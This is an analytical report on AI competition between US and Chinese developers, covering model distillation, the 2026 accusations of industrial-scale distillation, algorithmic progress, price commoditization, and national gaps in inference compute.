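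The follower pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Even thorough distillation takes little data compared with pretraining. R1 can be distilled into another model with about 4 billion tokens, 0.03 percent of the number DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

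Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold, across a broad range of skills. If the saving were threefold, a follower with a tenfold compute deficit would lag by between five and six months instead of 10.

Direct measurements of how much compute distillation saves are scarce. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that distilled models took between a half and a tenth as much compute to train as comparable small ones. One distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.8×10^22 FLOP, compared with 1.7×10^22 and 5.6×10^22 for two slightly larger models trained the ordinary way. Running the teacher took another 1.4×10^22 FLOP, shared among three distilled models. If a third of that is added to the distilled model's total, the other two models took 1.3 and 4.4 times as much compute.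 The distilled models were trained with the original technique, which requires the teacher's probabilities.

How well a skill transfers depends on the student as well as the teacher. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, solved 3 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, after training on questions and final answers alone. Training on step-by-step solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised its score to between 52 and 55 percent. On MATH, a harder set, the score rose only from 11 percent to between 12 and 16. The student could apparently copy a simple routine from worked examples, but it still failed on most of the harder problems.

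Specialist knowledge is also hard to fit into a small model. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 84 percent on MATH, not far below R1's 97 percent. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it scored 34 percent, compared with 72 percent for R1 and 25 percent for random guessing.

Skills that a model acquires by trial and error are even harder to copy. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on his blog Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which the model must make itself. A teacher model can supply the examples that get a student model started in a new field, but the follower must then build the practice environments and pay for the training. Beren (2026), in *Distillation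 Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that the major advances come from reinforcement learning. Beren's company distils because models are much cheaper and less trouble than human experts, and Beren thinks Chinese developers could hire experts at home if they had to.

Distillation also can't transfer skills that the teacher model's answers don't show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this explains K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws, where it scored 32 percent and the leading American models 76. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so a dataset built from Claude's answers would contain few examples. The explanation is plausible but untested, and K3 might have been weak at writing exploits anyway, because it takes long trial and error.

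Imitation alone can't take a student model past its teacher in the skills it copies. By the time a follower has collected the teacher's answers and trained on them, the leader is usually working on something better, which it may not release. A student can overtake its teacher if its developer adds improvements of its own. Lambert gives the example of an earlier Claude Sonnet, which beat Anthropic's larger Opus model. He attributes much of Sonnet's strength to distilling Opus, but he also credits fast iteration and good data, which a follower would have to supply itself.

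### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data.

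China rejected the charge. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as replying that distillation is a neutral and common technique and that American companies also use it on Chinese models.

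The ministry is right that the copying goes both ways. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model, Inkling. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict others from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

Even if the companies distilled, sources with an interest in the answer disagree about how much it helped them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

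Parts of the agencies' case don't fit the dates. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. They may mean later updates of V3 and R1, but GPT-5 couldn't have helped train the original models, which were the ones that shook the stock market. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 came out, and Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher.

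The agencies judge the importance of distillation largely by the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but volume is a poor measure of benefit. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. He dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. That may go too far, because at the average length implied by the top of his range, they would contain nearly 4 billion tokens, about as many as it takes to distil R1. But DeepSeek used some of them to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive ones.

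Distillation probably saved these companies much time and money, especially in fields where they had little data of their own. But it is unlikely to be the main reason they stayed close to the leaders, because they also trained large models from scratch and did their own reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's performance. Developers of open models have also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a follower may not need the newest American one.

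### Do better algorithms help everyone equally?

A method that reaches a follower is useful only if it works at the follower's scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Jack Sanderson, Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago separate advances that help at any scale from those that help only with large amounts of compute. They measure each advance by how much it reduces the compute needed to match the older method. The transformer reduces it 20- to 50-fold and mixture-of-experts designs 7- to 11-fold, and they class both as dependent on scale. Two advances that work at any scale, a better way of encoding word order and a way of keeping the network's internal values stable, each reduce it only about 1.7-fold.

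The group also trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Three advances that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger one, so these methods may help small developers most. Two supposedly scale-dependent methods wasted compute in the smaller model and made roughly no difference in the larger. This improvement with size was expected, but neither method saved compute at the sizes tested.

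Josephson estimates that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. DeepSeek could use several of these advances in V3, but finding the next one is harder for a follower. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies whether AI could speed up its own development, objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that an experiment that is small for a leading company may use hundreds of advanced chips.

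In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 3,360-fold total gain in algorithmic efficiency by 2023, at that year's compute levels. The move from older networks to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. They also warn that a valuable method may look useless in a small test.

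This matters less for today's followers than one might infer from the large numbers. Both of the big changes are public, and a follower that trains transformers is not competing against the older networks. Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of recent mixture-of-experts models grows 63 percent a year when measured against older networks, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A new scale-dependent method would still favour the leader, especially if the leader kept it secret.

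*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that developers found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If compute grew more slowly, researchers might put more effort into methods that need less of it, which would help followers. Better data could also help followers, and distillation is one way to get it. Epoch AI's Anson Ho thinks better data may account for much of the progress that researchers have credited to algorithms.

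### How much do company secrets matter?

Mertens and colleagues looked for proprietary technique by identifying companies whose models scored higher than expected for their compute and release date. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. But the study's measure of technique includes the use of teacher models, so Microsoft's advantage may come partly from distillation, since it trained its small Phi models partly on synthetic text.

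Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile. Some of that spread reflects specialisation, but it also suggests that companies don't have one reliable secret recipe that they apply to everything they train.

At the frontier, compute mattered far more than technique. This suggests that a follower with enough chips could get close to the leaders without knowing their secret methods, but a follower with too few chips would fall behind even if it knew every method. Below the frontier, proprietary and shared techniques contributed about equally to making small models more efficient. Existing capabilities should therefore keep getting cheaper, but more slowly than if every company published its methods.

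The evidence is weakest for the companies that matter most. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of compute for many closed models, and their figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to show whether either had an efficiency advantage. Their main analysis also leaves out reasoning models. When they added ten, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale, so technique may matter more now than it did in their data, which end in March 2025.

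## Are AI models becoming a commodity?

Models that match last year's best are nearly a commodity, while the newest ones still sell at a large premium. Customers now send much of their routine work to cheap open-weight models, but they still spend most of their money with closed developers.

### When do prices fall to cost?

A product is a commodity when buyers don't care who sells it to them. A miller who can buy identical wheat from a dozen farms takes the lowest offer, so no farm can charge much more than it costs to supply another tonne. For an AI model, the cost of supplying one more answer is mostly chips and electricity. If competition pushed prices down to that cost, the developer would never earn back what it spent on training.

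Prices fall that far only if buyers think the products are equal and can switch easily. When one model is better, its seller can charge extra, up to what the improvement is worth to the buyer:

highest price for the better model = rival's price + (value of the better model's work − value of the rival's work)

Suppose a follower's model saves a company $90 on a job and the leader's model saves it $100. The leader can charge up to $10 more. This premium disappears on jobs that both models do almost perfectly, but it can last on long software projects and other work that can always be done better.

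Buyers may also pay extra for a reliable service, tools that fit their existing software, or a supplier they trust with confidential data. A seller with lower prices can't take many customers from the leader if it lacks the chips to serve them, however good its model is.

Switching models is easy for some customers. The software company Vercel runa gateway that lets developers use many companies' models and switch between them by editing one line. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that three in four of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between June and July. Google's share of the gateway's tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to a quarter.

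New sellers can also attract customers quickly. Xiaomi, better known for phones and household gadgets, released its first AI models in 2025. Within 12 months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

### How fast are prices falling?

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Mozilla favours open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Threefold a year is slower than Epoch AI estimated in 2025, when it found that prices were falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

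Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and competition between them puts pressure on its price. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked 421 paid models over the 90 days ending November 19. Almost half of the open-weight models changed price at least once, compared with 6 percent of the closed ones. Not all of these changes were cuts, and about four in ten returned a model to an earlier price.

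The average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models. On Vercel's gateway, it dropped 13.6 percent in July, but Vercel calculated that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept June's mix of models. It fell another 23.2 percent in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

Some of the lowest prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that these prices are below the cost of running the models and that private lenders are covering the difference. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Mozilla calls this the first rise in an open-weight model's list price.

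Closed models cost several times as much as open-weight ones on average. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, put the typical ratio at 5.6 and found no measurable change since 2023. This is weak evidence that the gap is stable, because the margin of error includes anything from a 23 percent annual fall in the ratio to an 86 percent annual rise. The analysis also didn't match models by quality.

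Mozilla's comparison takes quality into account. In September, the best open-weight model was two points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, at 30 percent of the price. Mozilla's main open-weight example was Kimi K3, which is expensive for an open-weight model. On Vercel's gateway, K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. So even open-weight developers can charge more for a better model.

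### Why the cheapest token may not be the cheapest answer

Customers pay for tokens, but they want finished work. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, using these prices from spring 2026:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the service has stored from earlier | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
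| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Whether V4 or GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper depends on the job. Summarizing a new 10,000-token document in 1,000 tokens costs 2.1 cents with V4 and 1.2 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, rereads its earlier work at each step, so most of its input is already stored. An agent task with 20,000 tokens of new input, 500,000 of stored input and 10,000 of output costs 7.7 cents with V4 and 9.8 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

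These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens, but one may generate a much longer chain of reasoning than the other. CAISI measured the full cost of tasks that both models solved, and V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

That comparison leaves out failures, which can matter more than the price of tokens. Suppose each attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p, and costs a further h in staff time when it fails. If the customer keeps trying until the work is done:

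cost per completed task = (c + (1 − p)·h) / p

Suppose a closed model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while an open-weight model costs 20 cents and succeeds half the time. If failures cost nothing, a completed task costs $1.11 with the closed model and 40 cents with the open one. If each failure takes $5 of an engineer's time, a completed task costs $1.67 with the closed model and $5.40 with the open one. The closed model is cheaper once a failure costs more than about 80 cents.

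A model can cost five times as much per token as another and still save money on difficult work, but the cheaper model is the better choice for easy work, where both nearly always succeed.

### How much do customers use open-weight models?

Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, but their share of spending is much smaller. The July figures come from Vercel, the August ones from Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*:

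| 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

By October, open-weight models' share of tokens had passed 70 percent, according to heise online (2026). In August, the average token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much as the average token from an open-weight model.

Spending on closed models kept growing while they lost share. Total spending on the gateway rose 37 percent in July, so spending on closed models rose about 30 percent. Much of the open-weight traffic was therefore probably extra work, not work moved from closed models. Vercel likewise found that K3's traffic was mostly new.

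Open-weight models have a smaller share among the large companies that use Databricks, a data and AI platform. Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that their share rose from 7.3 percent of tokens in July to 30.9 percent in November. Databricks counts only models it hosts.

Neither platform represents the whole market. Developers who use a gateway like Vercel's are probably keener than most to switch models, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its data. But gateways also miss a lot of open-weight use. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks told customers it serves over 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. Lambert calls all existing measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

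Token counts are also a poor measure of how many teams use these models, because a few heavy users can generate most of the traffic. Only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*.

Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers and got a much higher figure. It found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But open models made it into live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often complained about computing costs and about security or compliance. Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough, so convenience and trust may protect closed developers even where quality no longer does.

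### Where do buyers still pay more?

Customers pay most for long and difficult work, especially programming. In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway for 30 percent of the tokens. DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, but Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the money spent on it.

Anthropic's average token cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's, up from 3.4 times in June. That overstates its premium for comparable models, because customers who wanted very cheap tokens had to buy them elsewhere, which left Anthropic with the expensive work. Its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost one-sixteenth.

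Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. They credit products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and doubt that benchmarks reflect real work. Mozilla cites a test of professional tasks on which Fable leads K3 by 92 points. If the scale works like chess ratings, Fable's work would beat K3's about 63 percent of the time. That may easily justify Fable's higher price for a law firm or a bank, but someone drafting routine emails might not notice the difference.

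In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026), the blogger Chris Selland asks whether the best models are already better than most customers need. He borrows the idea of "overshooting" from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who argued that customers eventually stop paying for further improvement and start choosing on price or convenience. Selland found that about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic went to models costing less than $1 per million input tokens and 3.3 percent to models costing $5 or more.

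A small share of traffic can still bring in most of the revenue. Tunguz (2026) estimated in *Model Release Exhaustion* that the typical mix on OpenRouter cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5. At those prices, a model priced like Fable 5 with 3.3 percent of the tokens would account for 58 percent of the revenue. Frontier models may therefore still be valuable, even though Selland's figures show that most tokens go to work that doesn't need one.

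### What do the leaders earn?

Anthropic's revenue is hard to reconcile with the idea that all models are becoming interchangeable. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing.

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however, in both percentage and dollar terms. Revenue rose about 47 percent from the previous quarter in the third quarter, after rising about 144 percent in the second. Those rates imply that the company added roughly $5.4 billion in the third quarter, down from roughly $6.8 billion in the second. It also made an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 percent of revenue, after a profit in the second quarter.

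Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, whereas commoditization would force it to cut prices or lose customers. In the spring, Anthropic had little reason to cut prices because it had more demand than it could serve. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* describes frequent outages and usage limits.

Other evidence is less favorable to the leaders. Ramp, which manages company spending, tracks how many American businesses pay for AI. In its data, Anthropic's share kept rising but more slowly, from 42.4 percent in June to 43.5 in July and 43.8 in August. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* also reports that businesses adopted Fable 5 more slowly than expected. Ramp's economist argues in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* that this slow adoption and the growing use of cheaper models threaten companies that rely on businesses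 spending ever more on frontier models.

By October, Tunguz (2026) was asking in *A Change in AI Strategy* whether models had just become commodities. He noted that OpenAI had cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 percent to win customers, and recalled an earlier debate about whether AI companies would end up like airlines, with high costs, low margins and similar products. Tunguz invests in software companies, which would benefit from cheap models.

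Lower prices don't reduce revenue if customers buy enough extra tokens. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 83 percent between early January and mid-November, but paid use grew 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, as EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports. Customers' response to lower prices has since weakened. Each 1 percent fall in price went with a 5.5 percent increase in use in the second quarter, but only 1.2 percent in the fourth. If that increase drops below 1 percent, further price falls would reduce total spending. In the latest four weeks, use rose 39 percent but spending didn't grow.

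### How long does a new model earn a premium?

A developer has to recover its training costs before rivals offer something equally good for less. If a model costs $1 billion to develop and competitors need eight months to match it, the developer has to earn $125 million a month from it on top of its running costs. That doubles to $250 million a month if competitors need only four months.

The follower's lag is only an upper limit on how long a new model keeps its premium. The model may lose that premium to a closed rival, or to its own successor, long before an open-weight model catches up. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic have together released a new model every 51 days on average during the current era of AI agents.

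Individual models already have short commercial lives. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If a model's sales halved every six weeks from launch, its lifetime sales would equal about nine weeks of sales at the launch rate.

But customers who stop using a model don't necessarily leave its developer. Anthropic has received more than 60 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month Vercel has measured, even though 81 percent of July's tokens went to models added in the previous six months. Anthropic keeps its price premium by replacing its models before customers find a cheaper equivalent.

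That strategy depends on each new model being worth a higher price. If returns to training diminish and developers find no better method, each new model will cost more to train and improve less, and the premium will shrink on any job where customers stop noticing the improvement. Fast growth has so far protected the leaders from this. With revenue growing twelvefold in a year, Anthropic could recover the same training cost much faster. Slower growth would make it much more costly for the leaders when rivals catch up quickly.

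### The Google memo of 2023

The argument that AI companies have no lasting advantage is more than three years old. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Meta's LLaMA weights had leaked two months earlier, and hobbyists were already adapting the model for about $100. The engineer argued that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good, and that small models that many people could improve quickly would beat giant ones in the long run.

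The engineer was right that open-weight models would spread and that leading developers could not keep a capability to themselves for long. But the strongest open-weight models came mainly from well-funded companies, not hobbyists, and Moonshot had to build a much larger model, K3, to get close to the frontier. The engineer was also wrong about what customers would pay for. Many now use open-weight models for routine work but still pay closed developers several times as much per token for the hardest jobs.

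## Does computing power for running models remain an advantage?

Two developers with equally good models can still be very unequal if one has far more inference compute. That developer can run more copies of its model, give each copy longer to think, serve more users and run more experiments on the next model. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that compute is the United States' main advantage over China, and that its research lead of a few months matters less. But a developer has to divide its chips among these four uses, and extra compute helps some of them much more than others.

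### One model in two data centres

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that it has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment on each building to work out how much electricity the computers inside could draw, then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were installed. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power.

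Suppose each site ran nothing but Kimi K3. A model needs about two operations per active parameter to write a token, and K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 208 billion operations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's peak speed at 1.6×10^20 operations a second. Chips that run language models spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so assume they reach 10 percent of that peak. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second:

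copies = (0.1 × 1.6×10^20) / (208×10^9 × 50) ≈ 1.5 million

Colossus 2 could run more than 21 million copies. Its owner could instead run 1.5 million copies with 14 times as much compute each for reasoning, or 3 million with seven times as much.

Different assumptions about speed and efficiency would change both counts but not the ratio, provided the two sites run the model equally well. But the ratio is still uncertain, because Cottier and Bye's 90 percent interval for Horinger's computing power is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 could have from 8 to about 31 times as much. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, when Colossus 2 would still have eight times as much even if it stopped growing today.

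### From two sites to two countries

Most AI computing happens outside such giant sites. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 of the largest, three of them in China, represent only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. National totals are therefore a better guide to what each country can do, although the estimates differ widely:

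| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by performance (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
| AI supercomputer performance (early 2025) | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| "Computing capacity" (Wu Hequan, September 2026) | 46% | 21% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Data-centre power (SemiAnalysis, end of 2026) | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |

Epoch AI's estimate is the most relevant because it covers AI chips and accounts for how powerful they are. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American figure covers compute acquired since 2022, and that the share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. Parrack puts the American advantage somewhat higher, at 9 to 1.

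The two lowest ratios probably reflect computing of all kinds. Wu, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave his figures at an industry conference, according to *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026). The power figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counted data centres of every sort. China can supply the electricity, but a gigawatt runs far fewer copies of a model on ordinary servers or inefficient chips.

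The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts machines by the country they are in. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, so the compute available to Chinese developers may be larger than China's national share suggests.

China is further behind in total compute than in models. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China and the United States both keep growing at that rate, a seventh of US compute would put China about 20 months behind, and a ninth would put it 22 months behind. The best estimate of its lag in models was six to eight months. One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. A country short of chips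 can still gather enough to train one very good model, but may not have enough to use it widely.

Wu expects China's share of computing capacity to reach 30 percent by 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, so a quick recovery in AI chips looks less likely.

### More copies

Extra copies are most useful when the work divides into separate pieces. If a government wants to check a million programs for security flaws, 14 times as many copies can finish in about a fourteenth of the time. Most projects also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence, n copies speed it up by this factor, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

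speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When a tenth of the work on a project is sequential, 14 copies of a model finish about six times as fast as one. But 1,400 copies finish only 8 percent faster than 100, even though that is also 14 times as many. An actor that already has plenty of copies therefore gains little on such a project from having 14 times as many.

A country with more computing power could start more projects instead. Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still put about nine times as many AI workers as China into its economy and armed forces. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. If four American companies each used that much for research, the ratio would fall to 14.

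Running nine times as many copies of a model won't necessarily produce nine times as much value. A sensible owner fills the most valuable jobs first, so additional copies do less valuable work. Some work also has to wait for people to approve it or for a physical experiment to finish. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how the gap in economic returns changes when one actor uses more compute to do more tasks, but they expect the answer to vary a great deal by field.

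Having more copies should remain an advantage longest in direct contests. A trading firm with 14 times as many copies as its rival can watch more markets, and a country with more copies can search more of an enemy's networks for weaknesses, however many copies the enemy has. Parrack also thinks the United States could field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. Outnumbering attackers gives less protection than it might seem to, because an attacker can send all its copies after one badly defended target.

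### Longer thinking

A developer can also spend extra compute on a single problem. One method is to let the model try many times and have a program pick out a correct answer, as it can with computer code that has tests. Fogelson and colleagues report that this formula often fits the results:

ln(success rate) ≈ a·k^b

Here k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants that researchers fit to the data. Suppose the model solves 20 percent of a set of problems at the first attempt, so a is about −1.6, and suppose b is −0.5. If one actor can always afford 14 times as many attempts as the other, their results are:

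| Smaller actor's attempts | Success | Larger actor's attempts | Success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 | 65% | 45 points |
| 14 | 65% | 196 | 89% | 24 points |
| 196 | 89% | 2,744 | 97% | 8 points |

The larger actor's 14-fold advantage adds 45 percentage points when attempts are scarce and 8 when both actors have many. The solve rate rises gradually with more attempts because real problems vary in difficulty. If every problem were equally hard, 14 attempts would solve 96 percent of them, not 65. The first few attempts solve the easier problems and leave those the model almost never gets right.

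The same pattern appears on other measures of success. Fogelson and colleagues cite work on board games in which playing strength eventually stopped rising as inference compute increased. The gains from inference compute on METR's task lengths also diminish sharply. Both measures have kept rising with training compute, so extra inference compute makes up for a weaker model only to a point.

Extra thinking is worth most on problems nobody has solved, where one success in thousands of attempts may justify the cost. It also matters where mistakes are very expensive. In the last row, the larger actor still fails on 3 percent of problems and the smaller one on 11 percent. For most other work, computing power for running models is the least durable of the four advantages.

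### When a little compute is enough

Many users will never need a large share of the world's chips. Under the assumptions used for Horinger, one H100 has enough computing power for about 19 copies of K3. A law firm that wants 100 agents working at once therefore needs the computing power of about five H100s. K3 is too big to fit in the memory of five H100s, so the firm would rent that computing power as part of a larger system. If those agents do everything the firm wants, it would gain nothing from access to Colossus 2.

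Running costs are also falling. By Mozilla's figures, the price of models in GPT-4's class fell roughly threefold a year. If the cost of running a model fell at that rate, a job that needs 14 times the compute an actor can afford today would become affordable in:

ln 14 / ln 3 ≈ 2.4 years

The larger actor's costs fall just as fast, so it can still do 14 times as much. This matters little when the amount of useful work is limited. A hospital that can afford to transcribe every consultation gains nothing from being able to transcribe each one 14 times. The advantage persists between rivals such as two armies or two trading firms, because their results depend partly on how much each can do relative to the other, and falling costs don't change that ratio.

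### More users

The compute needed to serve customers is roughly proportional to how much they use the model. A developer with 14 times the compute can therefore serve about 14 times as many similar customers, if it can find them. A developer without enough chips has to turn customers away, raise prices or make them wait.

Chinese developers have had to adapt to this by processing requests in large batches, which produces more tokens per chip but makes each user wait longer, as SemiAnalysis' *huawei ascend production ramp* described in 2025. DeepSeek still ran most of its tokens on Western chips, and its use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Brookings' *competing ai strategies for the us and china* attributes Chinese developers' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls, and finds it worst among startups. Alibaba planned to invest over $53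 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone.

This is good evidence that scarce chips slowed Chinese developers and their services, but it doesn't show how many customers they lost. Leading developers have also run short, as Anthropic did in spring 2026.

Demand may keep growing faster than the supply of chips. Li reports a forecast by the China Telecom Research Institute that China will use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030. Token use would grow more than fourfold a year, compared with the 3.3-fold growth in the world's AI computing capacity, though more efficient models could make up the difference. The institute's parent company sells cloud computing, so the institute has an interest in predicting high demand.

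A developer without chips can still reach users if someone else runs its model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American leadership in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A chip shortage in China therefore doesn't have to stop an American company from using K3 or DeepSeek's models.

Open weights shift the advantage to whoever owns the chips. An American cloud company that hosts K3 collects the revenue and decides how much capacity customers get, even if it has never trained a leading model. Compute for serving users should therefore stay valuable as long as demand exceeds supply, but it protects cloud companies more than it protects the developers of the best closed models.

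### More experiments

Developers can use many of the chips that run their current models to improve the next one, by generating attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning or, as Epoch AI points out, by testing whether new methods work at a larger scale.

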